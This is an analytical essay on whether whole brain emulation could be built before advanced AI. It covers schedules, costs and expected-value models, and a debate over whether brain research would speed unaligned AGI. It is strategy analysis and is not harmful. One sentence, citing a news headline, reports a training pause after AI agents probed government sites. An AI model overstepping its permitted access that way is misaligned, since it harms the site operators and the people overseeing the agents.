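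Marblestone and Payne also give medical and economic reasons for their proposal, including research on autism, schizophrenia and depression, new drug targets in the hypothalamus, and more energy-efficient computer chips. These benefits could justify the budget to a legislator who doubted that research on voles could help AI companies. They are less helpful to a funder interested only in safety, because a programme that must satisfy doctors, chip designers and neuroscientists may not prioritise the steering subsystem. Better brain-inspired chips might also speed up the AI development that worries such a funder.

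*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives a sceptical estimate that a $100 million investment in emulation would reduce existential risk by around three in a million, or about 0.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per billion dollars. Most of this benefit comes from a scenario in which governments halt AI development long enough for emulation to mature, and emulations then greatly reduce the risk. The inputs are mostly guesses, and someone who thought a long halt likely would get a much higher estimate.

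The estimate applies only to emulation. Mapping reward circuits could be useful without producing an emulation, but it has no comparable estimate. To make one, a funder would need at least a rough probability that knowing a circuit would lead to a better reward for an AI system. The hunger experiment would be a cheap way to start estimating that probability.

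## Whether emulation could arrive before advanced AI

The estimate of 0.3 basis points per billion dollars depends on a halt to AI development because its author does not expect emulation to be ready otherwise. To reduce the danger from AGI, emulations would have to work before it arrives, be affordable, and run fast enough to be useful. If they were late, someone would have to delay AGI. Foresight Institute lists Sandberg's talk at the 2023 workshop under a title that covers the possible outcomes, "Match Made in Heaven, Tortoise vs. Hare Race, Or too Little, Too Late?"

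### Adding up the schedules

One simple test of the strategy is to add the Berkeley workshop's estimates to 2024, the year it took place. The estimates for high-fidelity emulation were ten years of research and five of construction. Rao does not say whether these could overlap, so the total is 10 to 15 years, which gives a completion date between 2034 and 2039.

By October 2026 nobody had funded a project on this scale, so the table also shows what happens if work starts in 2027.

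| Schedule for a human emulation | Years | Finished if begun in 2024 | Finished if begun in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-fidelity, comparison of pathways | 7 | 2031 | 2034 |
| High-fidelity, building overlaps with research | 10 | 2034 | 2037 |
| High-fidelity, building follows research | 15 | 2039 | 2042 |
| Low-fidelity, working group | Up to 20 | 2044 | 2047 |

The AGI forecasts include the median answers to two questions in a July 2026 list from Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast events. The others come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), for which the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records).

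| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a set of tests, including a conversation test, exam questions and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
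| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 |

No schedule finishes before the first Metaculus date. Only the seven-year schedule finishes before the second, and only if work had begun in 2024, but nearly all of them finish before the institute's dates. Whether emulation could arrive before advanced AI therefore depends more on the choice of forecast than on the choice of emulation method.

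None of these events is quite the right deadline. A system could pass Metaculus's easier tests without being dangerous, and an AI might do most AI research, or cause a catastrophe, long before it outperformed leading professionals in every desk job. Emulations would also need to be ready some time before the deadline, so that emulated researchers had time to work on alignment.

The institute's dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which its median expert thought 80% likely. Combining the two answers gives a roughly 60% chance (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) that AGI comes after 2050 or not at all this century. Either outcome would leave emulation plenty of time, but the institute warned in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

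The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, tracks the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimates that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. A ten-year emulation programme would span 27 to 30 doublings. The trend may well end sooner, but even if it continued for only a few more years, emulation would come too late.

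Other forecasts for emulation are mostly later than the workshop's. If researchers first succeed in emulating a brain with fewer than a million neurons, Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one in the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher and the human emulation 20 to 50 years later. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* gives Sandberg's median forecast for emulation as 2064.

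### Why critics expect AGI first

A software engineer at the Princeton laboratory that led work on the fly connectome told Byrnes that Byrnes's hopes for brain mapping were too high. The engineer's colleagues thought a whole mouse connectome might be possible in roughly a decade, and even that was "somewhat optimistic". Imaging faced fundamental barriers to scaling up, people still had to correct the tracing, and good training data for better tracing software was hard to obtain. The engineer thought whole primate connectomes might take a few decades and firmly expected AGI before emulation.

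Byrnes replied that he had described a hope, not a forecast. He had written that he was "not crazy to hope" for whole primate connectomes in the 2020s and human ones in the 2030s, mainly because of the barcoding E11 Bio was developing. E11 Bio has since demonstrated its barcodes in mouse tissue. But in 2026 no one had yet produced a connectome of a whole mouse, so a primate connectome by 2029 looks very unlikely.

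Byrnes agrees with the engineer about emulation itself. He has guessed that it is something like a century away, adding "really who knows", but he would not rule out brain-like AGI within 20 or 30 years. He thinks an AGI's source code could leave out much of the brain's complexity, whereas someone copying a person must reproduce that complexity or show that it doesn't matter. He considers emulation very unlikely to come first, even with dedicated funding.

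### Dalrymple's moonshot

The most detailed public argument for a faster schedule is *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a written discussion from November 2023. Dalrymple, known online as davidad, had said that his plan might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. He discussed it with Sandberg, Thiergart and the organiser. The organiser liked the idea of running alignment researchers faster instead of making them more productive.

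Dalrymple started from a common argument that an emulation can ignore most of the brain's chemistry. People react quickly, so individual neurons must respond even faster, and in that time chemicals can diffuse only across the tiny gap at a synapse. All other signaling must be electrical, and voltages in the brain exist across cell membranes. On this argument, an emulation needs to capture only membranes and synapses.

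Dalrymple thought people were wrong to conclude that the shape of the membranes would be enough. Proteins in a membrane determine how it responds, and he guessed that at least dozens of kinds behave differently enough to matter. He put the chance that measuring them would block the project at about 70%, compared with about 30% for glia. Laboratories might identify the proteins by washing the tissue with one set of fluorescent tags after another, or by joining several dyes into a single multicoloured tag. He was unsure the second method would work, and said chemistry was his weakness.

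Another participant worried more that researchers would fail to connect experiments on living tissue, scanning and simulation into a process that lets them find their mistakes. If a simulation doesn't match the tissue, the cause could be the simulator, the scan, the experiment or some mechanism nobody has thought of. Researchers could also make a bad model fit by adjusting enough settings. Organoids would be good to practice on, though at the time nobody in the discussion knew of anyone trying to emulate one.

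The organiser asked for a cost estimate, and Dalrymple worked one out for imaging with light microscopes:

1. The human brain and spinal cord have a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres. Expanding the tissue elevenfold in each direction gives 1.9 cubic metres.
2. One microscope images about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres per second, so the whole job takes 1.9 × 10¹⁴ microscope-seconds.
3. Ten years is about 3 × 10⁸ seconds, so finishing in that time takes about 600,000 microscopes.
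4. At $200,000 each, the microscopes cost $120 billion, before research and staff.

Mass production could greatly reduce this cost. If each doubling of output cut the price by 20%, then after about 19 doublings a microscope would cost 1.4% as much as the first.

X-rays would be far cheaper. Dalrymple estimated that the imaging would take about 3,000 years of synchrotron beam time, assuming engineers could make current X-ray imaging ten times faster. Three hundred beamlines could do that in ten years for $3 billion. Dalrymple's plan needs far more beamlines than Collins's, which uses only one, partly because Dalrymple assumed much greater tissue expansion to measure the size of each synapse.

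But X-rays can distinguish very few tags, so this saving depends on whether researchers can infer a neuron's proteins from its shape. To find out, they would first have to measure the proteins under light microscopes in samples from every brain area. So the cheaper route still requires solving the problem that Dalrymple thought most likely to stop the more expensive one.

The strongest objection came from a reader, Benson-Tilsen, who pointed out that the argument from reaction times covers responses lasting a few seconds, while most of the work people want from a researcher takes much longer and may depend on changes to synapses. Dalrymple agreed that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories.

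The organiser thought that a mathematics olympiad gold medallist, uploaded on the way into the exam with every synapse frozen, might still do well. Another reader answered that the important learning had happened in the months before, and that an emulated physicist who couldn't build on new ideas would not write groundbreaking papers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal olympiad scores for AI systems in 2025, so an upload that could do no more than this would now add little.

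Dalrymple thought short-term thinking might be enough if people could divide hard problems into small independent pieces, but he was unsure that they could. He didn't expect uploading to save the world even if uploads had working memory and could learn, which was partly why he was no longer pursuing it. The discussion makes a human brain scan before 2040 look possible with a very large budget, but it gives much less support for emulated researchers by then.

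### What an emulated worker would cost

An emulation that arrived in time could still be too expensive to use. Cannell's talk in *WBE* (2023) gives two reasons for emulating people: personal survival and the economic value of emulated workers. He argues that the second requires economic parity, meaning that an emulation must cost no more than an AGI doing the same work. He divides the emulation's cost into scanning, imaging and running costs.

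As a formula, with all costs per hour of work, parity requires

F/H + R ≤ A,

where F is the one-off cost of scanning and imaging, H is the number of hours that all the copies work, R is the running cost and A is the cost of AI that does the same job. Cannell compares imaging with AGI training, since developers can spread either cost over many copies. Running costs recur for every copy.

The analysis behind the 0.3-basis-point estimate also covers running costs, and the AI model Claude did much of the calculation. Storing the changing state of a human brain's synapses would take about 2 petabytes of memory, even after leaving out many weak ones. Nvidia's H100 AI chip holds 80 gigabytes, so one emulation would need roughly 20,000 of them. At $2 per chip per hour, the emulation would cost $40,000 an hour, within a range of $20,000 to $80,000.

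Speed is also limited, because the chips must exchange signals every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time. The author thinks running at about five times human speed is feasible and ten times is unlikely. At the higher speed, an hour of work would cost $8,000. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, so an emulation would be 40 to 200 times as expensive as hiring the person it was copied from.

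Imaging would cost little compared with running the emulations. If a scan costs $4 billion and 1,000 copies each run for a year at human speed, the scan would add about $460 to the cost of each hour of emulation, compared with $40,000 for computing. The copies would also occupy 20 million H100-equivalent chips, half the 40 million the author expects the world to have at the end of 2026.

In a talk listed in Foresight Institute's *2023 WBE Workshop Report* (2023), Andregg warned about communication costs, which suggests that counting only chips underestimates the cost of the hardware. At his price of $10 per gigabit per second, each petabit per second of traffic would add $10 million in networking equipment.

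Emulation looks even more expensive when compared with AI. A language model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while an emulation that took as long as a person to write it would cost around a million times as much. AI companies could have a language model do an emulated person's job with almost no increase in their computing bill.

Engineers might make emulations much cheaper by training a smaller network to imitate the full simulation. Joseph Carlsmith estimates that about 10¹⁵ operations per second might be enough to do the brain's cognitive work, about 1/600 of the central estimate for a detailed emulation. If the running cost fell by the same factor, it would be about $67 an hour, less than the professional's pay but far more than the language model's few cents. But the smaller network would share low-fidelity emulation's weakness in unfamiliar situations.

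A government that wanted only a few trusted overseers could pay more than parity allows. Running one emulation for a year would cost about $350 million. The author expects the world to have 100 million H100-equivalent chips by the end of 2027, and 1% of those could run about 50 emulations. That might be affordable if the overseers did something neither people nor AI could do. But at five times human speed, they would still be much slower than the systems they oversaw.

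### The 0.3-basis-point estimate

The estimate assumes that AGI comes first and then helps to build emulations, which takes another 12 months, while a global moratorium prevents anyone from developing more powerful AI. Money spent now is useful only if emulations are ready before the moratorium collapses and would not have been without that money.

The author estimates that $100 million spent before AGI would save about 0.3 months of those 12. If AGI is five years away, for example, the whole field's work might save one month, and the investment would account for about 30% of the field's spending. With longer timelines, the field would save more time, but the investment would be a smaller share of its spending.

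If the moratorium has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, the chance that it collapses during the Δ months saved is about

hΔe^(−hT),

where T is the time needed to build emulations. This is greatest when h = 1/T. With Δ = 0.3 and T = 12, the maximum is 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or about 0.9%. The author uses 0.3%, since the moratorium is unlikely to have exactly the most favourable collapse rate.

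The other inputs are a 10% chance that emulations would be useful in principle, a 10% chance that a moratorium is then politically possible, and a reduction in existential risk of 10 percentage points, or 1,000 basis points, if emulations arrive in time. The result is

0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 0.03 basis points

for $100 million, or 0.3 per billion dollars.

If a moratorium is 50% likely instead of 10%, the result rises fivefold to 1.5 basis points per billion dollars. That equals the author's figure for the first $10 million of spending, which might be worthwhile by the author's standard. The investment can therefore go from clearly poor to borderline depending on how likely one thinks a moratorium is.

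The 10% chance that emulations would be useful has just as much influence, and it partly reflects the author's doubts that a copied person would be trustworthy.

### Faster progress through AI and money

Proponents can answer that the schedules assume too little help from AI. Rao reports that people at the Berkeley workshop repeatedly said that AI research tools and better microscopes could shorten timelines considerably. A participant in the moonshot discussion ranked the steps by how soon AI might speed them up:

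1. Turning images into a connectome, which AI had been accelerating since about 2017
2. Modelling a nervous system's activity from its connectome
3. Directing microscopes to collect more information with less light or fewer electrons
4. Designing microscopes and automated sample preparation
5. Planning their manufacture and keeping a large number of them working

The recent evidence on tracing supports the first step. The second looks harder because the OmniMouse results suggest that recordings are the main shortage, and better AI cannot easily make up for missing data. Schons likewise expects extraordinary acceleration in some parts of the process but doubts that the gains will multiply across its dozens of interdependent steps.

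Even AGI would have to wait for biology. The author of the 0.3-basis-point estimate gives these times for an emulation project with AGI's help:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Work out how neurons respond and change | 3–12 months |
| Scan, emulate and test a mouse | 2–4 months |
| Scan a human brain | 2–4 months |

These times add up to 7 to 20 months, because each step depends on the one before. Cultured neurons alone take one to three months to mature before an experiment can begin. If these times are right, AI could cut the schedule from decades to a year or two, but an AI capable of that would be close to the AGI that emulation was supposed to precede. The reply is strongest if there is a long period in which AI is very good at science but not yet dangerous.

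More money could also shorten the schedule, especially for imaging, because thousands of microscopes can work at once. The author estimates that 16,000 microscopes, costing about $4 billion, could scan a human brain in a year. Dalrymple's earlier estimate was 600,000 microscopes working for ten years. The newer estimate is far lower mainly because it is based on much faster optics. Microscopes with such optics exist, but engineers would still have to combine them with tissue preparation that reveals individual synapses.

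Money is less effective at providing skilled people. In such a small field, a sudden billion dollars would at first go mostly to hiring, training and new laboratories. The author expects the money to have almost no useful effect if AGI is less than five years away. As of 2026, there is little evidence on this point because governments and donors have not yet tried spending at that level.

Partial results are more likely than full emulation to arrive before advanced AI. Payne allowed a decade for useful connectomics, ending in 2034. The Comparative Brain Connectome Initiative would need five years, so if it started in 2027, it would finish its reward-circuit maps in 2032, about when Metaculus forecasters expect the first general AI system. But the proposal still has no funding, and AI developers would need more time to turn a map into a training method. The interpretability work that already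 borrows from neuroscience does not have to wait for either.

### How long a pause would have to last

Delaying AGI would give emulation more time to catch up. On the workshop's high-fidelity schedules, a project begun in 2027 would finish between 2037 and 2042, so AGI would have to be delayed about five to ten years beyond Metaculus's forecast of October 2032. On Schons's central forecast, the delay would have to be about 15 years or more.

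The pauses of 2026 were much shorter or narrower. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had stopped one kind of training for two weeks that summer. In September it paused training of its latest models until it was confident it had better safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to coordinate on how fast it advances. But the US president rejected slowing down, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

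These events make a slowdown more plausible than when the Berkeley group wrote its estimates, but they don't show that governments would maintain one for a decade. A company that waits for better safeguards can start again when it has them, whereas the emulation strategy would require every leading developer to wait for brain emulation, which researchers have not yet achieved even for a worm.

A pause that began before AGI would also change the cost-effectiveness calculation, because emulation researchers would have to work without AGI's help. If they needed 20 years (240 months), saving 0.3 months would reduce the risk of being too late by at most 0.3/(2.718 × 240), or about 0.05%. But early investment might save much more time in a long programme, though nobody has good evidence for how much. If $100 million saved a full year, the maximum reduction would be 1.8%, twice the maximum in the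 original calculation.

The terms of the pause would matter as well as its length. A ban on all powerful AI might stop improvements to the software that traces neurons. A limit on large computing clusters could prohibit the 20,000 chips needed to run one emulation. To help emulation catch up, governments would have to restrict training of more general AI, allow specialised scientific tools, and give emulation projects access to the hardware they were keeping from AI developers.

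## Whether brain research would speed up unsafe AI

A pause on AGI would do little to help emulation if emulation research gave AI developers a new way to build AGI. Both supporters and critics of emulation worry about this spillover, because it could leave people worse off than if nobody had pursued emulation.

### What the workshops conceded

Foresight Institute warned in its 2023 report that understanding the core of human cognition "might fast-track AI progress". It also mentioned a concern that some neurotechnology advances could lead to the rapid creation of non-human intelligence. Thiergart told the participants that keeping technical insights confidential was an important consideration.

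In the 2024 workshop's comparison of approaches, Rao lists the benefits of brain-like AGI as AI that is easier to interpret and control, and a chance to apply neuroscience to alignment, as Byrnes does. Rao gives the main risk as "Faster development of unaligned AGI enabled by same research program", and also warns of "exfohazards", information that becomes dangerous once it spreads beyond the group that holds it.

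Neither workshop report quantifies the risk. The participants' plans also conflicted, since the Berkeley group on low-fidelity emulation asked for open data a year after Thiergart had recommended caution. Schons goes further and treats transfer to other technologies as a reason to build emulations. He describes them as tools for studying the computational solutions found in nature, "so that we might deploy them elsewhere". This is an ordinary scientific hope, but people worried about spillover want to avoid such transfer.

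### The ordering problem

Byrnes's reason for expecting brain-like AGI before emulation has four steps:

1. To copy a brain, researchers must find out which of its many details matter.
2. They can't do this without learning what the parts are for, including how the brain learns.
3. Anyone who understands the brain's learning algorithms can write them as software and train the result from scratch, without any particular person's memories.
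4. This is easier than copying a person, so somebody does it first.

The resulting AGI would learn as people do but would have no particular reason to share their values.

Byrnes thinks AGI based on the brain's algorithms could arrive years before brain emulation, even if someone had already stored a complete human connectome. An AGI developer who didn't understand one part of the brain could replace it with something artificial, while an emulation project would have to get that part right. The natural way to run the brain's algorithms on a chip might differ from the way neurons run them, so the emulation project would have to translate a person's memories into a new format, perhaps with losses. The project might also need data that the connectome lacks. An adult brain has adapted to a particular body, so its emulation might work badly without a body.

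In support, Byrnes cites his own short post on the views of Randal Koene, who has promoted emulation since 1994, according to MIRI's *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014). Koene's talk at the 2023 workshop suggests why an advocate might agree that understanding is necessary. He put system identification, which means working out a system's rules from its behaviour, ahead of simply collecting data, and warned that errors accumulate and that the number of possible parameter settings grows very rapidly. Researchers need some idea of what a circuit does to choose between so many models. However, they could know the rules for individual neurons without knowing how a brain learns, so this view is compatible with Koene's 2019 argument that emulation need not reveal much about intelligence.

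The opposing claim, the central hypothesis of the 2008 roadmap, is that people can copy a brain before they understand how it works. Byrnes associates this view with Dalrymple and Hanson in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), though he says he may have misunderstood them. Dalrymple's plan in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* would put the idea into practice by using AI to infer from images how neurons behave, without anyone knowing what a circuit computes.

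Byrnes replies that even the fastest modern computer can't run the 1972 video game *Pong* in real time if it has to simulate every transistor, whereas a programmer who understands the game can rewrite it easily. The comparison applies only partly to emulation projects, which already plan to use simplified neurons. The fly model with one fitted number also reproduced feeding responses without a general theory of the fly's brain. But the ordering problem is mainly about learning. That model can't learn, and nobody has yet copied an animal's ability to learn without understanding how that ability works.

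### Partial brain emulations

In 2026, another critic argued more broadly that emulation research is harmful by default. Unlike Byrnes's, this argument applies even if nobody understands how the brain works.

The critic has little objection to emulation as a goal. An emulated person would be close to an aligned AGI, and could become more intelligent and then prevent unaligned AGI from killing everyone. The critic thinks that AGI would otherwise most likely wipe out humanity, so a powerful emulated person would be worth the considerable risk. The objection is to what researchers would produce on the way:

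1. An emulation must reproduce many aspects of the brain, and researchers will not master them all at once.
2. Long before they can emulate a person, they will be able to make partial brain emulations.
3. Some of these will contain part of what makes human brains so capable.
4. AI developers will build the useful parts into systems that lack human values.
5. Most projects will therefore speed up unsafe AI without ever producing an emulation.

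The critic uses "partial brain emulation" more broadly than the 2008 roadmap did. The critic's definition includes an accurate long-term model of a single neuron, which could not speak or think, and the methods and tools for making such models.

The first two steps are plausible. Some brain regions are much easier to reach than others, and some types of cell are rare. A project would avoid partial results only if its scanner produced nothing useful until the work was nearly complete and then produced everything. The field has instead produced partial results, such as maps of single cubic millimetres of brain tissue and recordings of about half a worm's neurons.

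Whether partial results would lead to dangerous AI is less certain. The critic argues that copying some of the brain's ability is much easier than copying a person's character. Developers can easily measure whether a system is useful, but not whether it is good in the way a person is. Filling gaps with machine learning would increase the danger, because it would show developers how to combine parts copied from a brain with parts trained for performance.

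One reader objected that a careful project would start with flies and mice, and that an emulated mouse would never become a superintelligence however long it ran. The critic answered that someone else could take the mouse's cortex, make it many times larger and train it by ordinary machine learning. If that failed, they could try again with the monkey or chimpanzee that the careful project would emulate next.

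Nobody knows whether an enlarged mouse cortex would learn better than existing AI. It might be slow and expensive, or need a body and a long childhood. An emulated chimpanzee that could learn would be a more serious concern. The critic is right that starting with small animals doesn't remove this concern, because it tests whether the method works but doesn't control who uses the results.

The critic compares the situation to AI safety research. In the critic's view, safety researchers who worked publicly on systems resembling AGI made AI more capable without solving alignment, while those who avoided such systems learned too little to solve it. Many safety researchers would dispute this account, but the critic's argument about brain research doesn't depend on it.

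The critic concludes that research does harm if it solves anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problems, and becomes very valuable only when nearly all of them are solved. The critic calls the percentages rough and the opinion recently formed, and admits to not being an expert in neuroscience. The critic also allows that AI developers might find partial emulations harder to use than the argument assumes.

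### Secret projects and copy-only projects

A project could try to avoid spillover by keeping all its results secret until it had a working emulation. The critic considers this implausible for a project so large, difficult and long. Staff would leave and take their skills with them, and just learning that something was possible could encourage other groups.

Current projects are moving toward openness. E11 Bio shares its images and code, and the Comparative Brain Connectome Initiative would publish everything. Openness helps other scientists check the work and gives taxpayers something for their money. A secret project would lose both advantages, and errors would be harder to find in a model too complicated for any one group to check. Foresight Institute also expected emulation to need a fairly big organisation or collaboration with a shared understanding of the work, which is hard to achieve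 while telling each person as little as possible.

A copy-only project would instead avoid learning anything that AI developers could use. It would not look for the brain's algorithms or produce simplified descriptions or accurate models of small pieces. In principle, its staff could scan every atom of a brain and simulate them all. If that failed, they would close the project and publish nothing.

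The critic accepts that this is logically possible but doubts it could succeed. A real project would have to leave out detail to save computing power and test its methods on small pieces of brain before trying a whole one. Even if its staff learned nothing about how the brain works, their tools for copying a whole brain could also copy a piece of cortex. Someone could then train that piece without understanding it, as developers train language models they don't fully understand.

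An emulation would be safer to develop if it left out the slower changes involved in learning, which are probably what AI developers would most want. But such a short-lived emulation would add little to current language models, which removes much of the reason to develop one. Another participant in the discussion suggested combining many emulations that each last a few seconds or minutes, but the critic asked how they would improve on AI systems that can already work for longer.

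### When the gamble pays

A simple inequality shows what supporters and critics disagree about. Let p be the chance that a project produces an emulation in time, G the benefit if it does, and h the harm from its partial results, which occurs whether or not the project succeeds. The project is worthwhile if

pG > h, or equivalently p > h/G.

Suppose a successful project would reduce existential risk by 10 percentage points (G), but the project has a 20% chance of bringing AGI forward by six months. If each of those months adds 0.1 percentage points of risk because people have less time to prepare, the expected added risk is h = 0.2 × 6 × 0.1 = 0.12 points. The project then needs at least a 1.2% chance of success to offset that risk.

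The table varies these assumptions. All of the numbers are illustrative, and G and h are in percentage points of existential risk.

| Assumption | p | G | pG | h | Worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success is fairly plausible | 5% | 10 | 0.5 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Success is unlikely | 1% | 10 | 0.1 | 0.12 | No |
| An emulation would rarely be useful | 5% | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.12 | No |
| AI developers gain little | 1% | 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | Yes |

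G is 0.1, which is the 10-point reduction in risk multiplied by the two 10% probabilities in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. At that value, even certain success would not make up for a harm of 0.12 points.

The author's estimate that a $100 million investment would reduce risk by 0.03 basis points (0.0003 percentage points) doesn't account for spillover. If each month of earlier AGI adds 0.1 percentage points of risk, bringing AGI forward by an average of about two hours would cancel the benefit. This doesn't show that the investment would have such an effect, but a funder who accepts such a small expected benefit can't ignore even slight spillover.

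The inequality treats every project as equally harmful, but a project that fails early may produce nothing useful to AI developers. To allow for this, let a be the chance that a project gets far enough to produce useful partial results, and H the harm if it does. Then h = aH, and the condition becomes

p/a > H/G.

The left side is the chance that a project finishes once the dangerous results exist, assuming every successful project passes through that stage. In the first example, H is 0.6 points, so this chance must be above 6%. The critic's case is strongest here, because a project could reach this stage and still have to work out memory, mood and many other features of a person.

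Partial results could also help with safety. *Digital people could make AI safer* suggested that the neuroscience might be useful long before anyone achieved emulation, for example through brain-computer interfaces that help with alignment. If b is the benefit from such results, the condition is pG + b > h. A project with no chance of producing an emulation can still be worthwhile if b > h. Byrnes makes this kind of argument for connectomics.

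AGI timelines affect both the benefits and the risks of emulation research. If AGI is only a few years away, emulation will probably arrive too late to help, and its partial results too late to do much harm. A long pause would give emulation more time to succeed, but would also make spillover into AGI research more dangerous. Governments can limit large computing clusters more easily than theoretical work or small experiments. The critic worries that emulation research during a pause would in effect be research on AGI algorithms.

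### Whether connectomics is an exception

In reply, Byrnes agreed with much of the critic's argument. If someone announced an emulation project without giving details, he would guess, without much confidence, that it was harmful, and he would want to ask questions. But he thinks whole-brain connectomics is an exception, and that some mapping projects are among the best things people could do.

His main reason, which he also gave in 2023, is that a map of the cortex shows what an animal has learned, not how it learned it. Language models are already very good at applying existing knowledge, but in his view they lack the ability to work out something genuinely new, and such a map would not reveal how to give them that ability. He adds that the map would mostly show circuits that small laboratories have already studied in detail, and that researchers already have atlases of the genes used by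 each type of cell in the mouse cortex.

Byrnes expects maps to help more with the steering subsystem, which he estimates contains a few thousand distinct groups of neurons. Specialists characterise about ten more groups each year, and at that rate the work would take several centuries. A map could show them which groups to study first.

He also argues that people can build AGI without knowing how the brain computes rewards, so progress on that question need not bring AGI closer. He contrasts this with a common mistake in alignment research, where someone finds that certain knowledge is necessary for alignment and publishes it without noticing that it is also necessary for building AGI.

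The critic was only slightly persuaded, because a whole-brain map includes the cortex, the human cortex may differ from a mouse's in important ways, and publishing a connectome would probably make partial emulation easier. The critic also distrusts the people who judge these risks, since many researchers have said their work would help safety much more than it sped up AI, and funders have often been unable to tell who was right. The critic compares a funder to a used-car buyer who can't tell which car, if any, is a good deal.

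Byrnes thinks the history justifies suspicion but doesn't settle any particular case. He would accept a risk of speeding up AGI only if the safety benefits were large. He also considers an indefinite halt to basic AI research extremely unlikely, so he thinks somebody will eventually have to solve alignment. The critic is more hopeful about delay and less hopeful about alignment research, which explains much of their disagreement about connectomics.

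Byrnes has the better argument about a map on its own. The worm's connectome has been available since 1986, but nobody has worked out the worm's learning rules from it, let alone built a new kind of AI. But his exception doesn't cover everything proposed in the 2025 emulation report, which would combine maps with recordings and stimulation of the same animals. Comparing brains at different ages or after different training could also reveal how experience changes connections. These studies would be more useful than a single map for emulation and, for the same reason, for finding the brain's learning algorithm.

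Researchers interested only in reward circuits could reduce the risk by publishing maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem before maps of the cortex. They would lose some information about how the regions work together, and other neuroscientists would reasonably object to waiting for the cortex maps. The delay would also achieve little if Byrnes is right about the cortex.

### What AI has taken from neuroscience

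Supporters can also point out that AI has advanced with little recent help from neuroscience. The main ideas it borrowed are decades old. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a simplified neuron that adds up its inputs and fires above a threshold, which led to artificial neural networks. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that some cells in the cat's visual cortex respond to an edge in one position, while others respond to an edge anywhere within a larger area. Kunihiko Fukushima used this arrangement in an artificial network in 1980, and related networks came to dominate computer vision after 2012.

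A later example is the system DeepMind trained to play Atari games, which it described in *Nature* in 2015. It stored its experiences and learned from them again later, and its designers compared this to the way the hippocampus seems to replay an animal's experiences.

Ideas have also moved from AI to neuroscience. Computer scientists developed the concept of reward-prediction error, partly from psychologists' work on how animals learn. In the 1990s, neuroscientists found that dopamine neurons appear to signal a similar error. Language models were inspired less by the brain. Developers train them with backpropagation, which has no clearly established counterpart in the brain, and their transformer architecture came from work on machine translation.

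This history gives some support to each side. AI researchers borrowed simple principles, often from recordings of a few cells, and didn't need large maps. That supports Byrnes's view that a connectome would add little, but it also means a discovery about learning could spread in a single short paper. About fifty years passed between Hubel and Wiesel's experiments and the success of computer vision, but AI companies now have far more money, computing power and staff to try such an idea.

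MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) is a more direct test, because the research agency of the US intelligence services funded it partly to find principles in the cortex that would improve machine learning. The project has been very useful to neuroscientists, but no leading AI system is known to depend on its findings. Training AI directly on brain data has brought only modest gains in robustness and speech recognition, though these show that some transfer is possible.

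The critic agrees that little has transferred from neuroscience to AI so far but doesn't find this reassuring. The reason may be that neuroscience is still far from explaining the brain, in which case its contribution could grow quickly as emulation gets closer. This is reasonable, but it also suggests that today's small projects carry little risk. The critic's concern applies much more strongly to a well-funded project that is close to reproducing how a mammal learns.

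Other readers argued that spillover hardly matters because AI companies are progressing so fast that they will build superintelligence without help from neuroscience unless governments stop them. The critic replied that this argument is hard to reconcile with the usual case for emulation. If an emulated person could save the world by becoming more intelligent, that person must have some ability that AI systems lack. Researchers would have put this ability into a computer before they finished the emulation, and AI developers could copy it.

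This reply is effective against plans for a superhuman emulation, but less so against plans for an emulated overseer. An overseer might be useful because people trusted it, even if AI systems were already more capable. The partial emulations built on the way to it might then contain little that AI developers wanted.

### Flourish

Some investors think AI developers can still learn from the brain. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) reports, citing *Wired*, that the company is valued at $2.5 billion and that Bezos, the founder of Amazon, provided about a fifth of the money. Alphabet's investment arm GV also invested. The round is more than three times the five-year budget of the proposed Comparative Brain Connectome Initiative.

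The critic and press coverage both describe Flourish as an attempt to find the brain's core algorithm. According to *Flourish, une startup soutenue par Jeff Bezos, lève 500 millions de dollars*, the company's neuroscientists and AI researchers are running biological experiments to discover the fundamental algorithm of thought. They want to use it to make AI consume less energy and keep learning after its initial training. Flourish is not trying to emulate a person, and the coverage presents it as a way to improve AI, not as a safety project.

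РБК-Україна's *ChatGPT може стати застарілим* (2026), also based on *Wired*, gives more detail. Flourish is buying electron microscopes and studying cortical columns, small repeating units of the cortex. It hopes to transfer the mathematical principles it finds to silicon chips, and is designing a memory system modelled on the hippocampus. It expects a full counterpart of the human brain to take seven to ten years, with the first commercial products much sooner. On that schedule, it would finish between 2033 and 2036, earlier than most of the emulation schedules that start in 2027 would.

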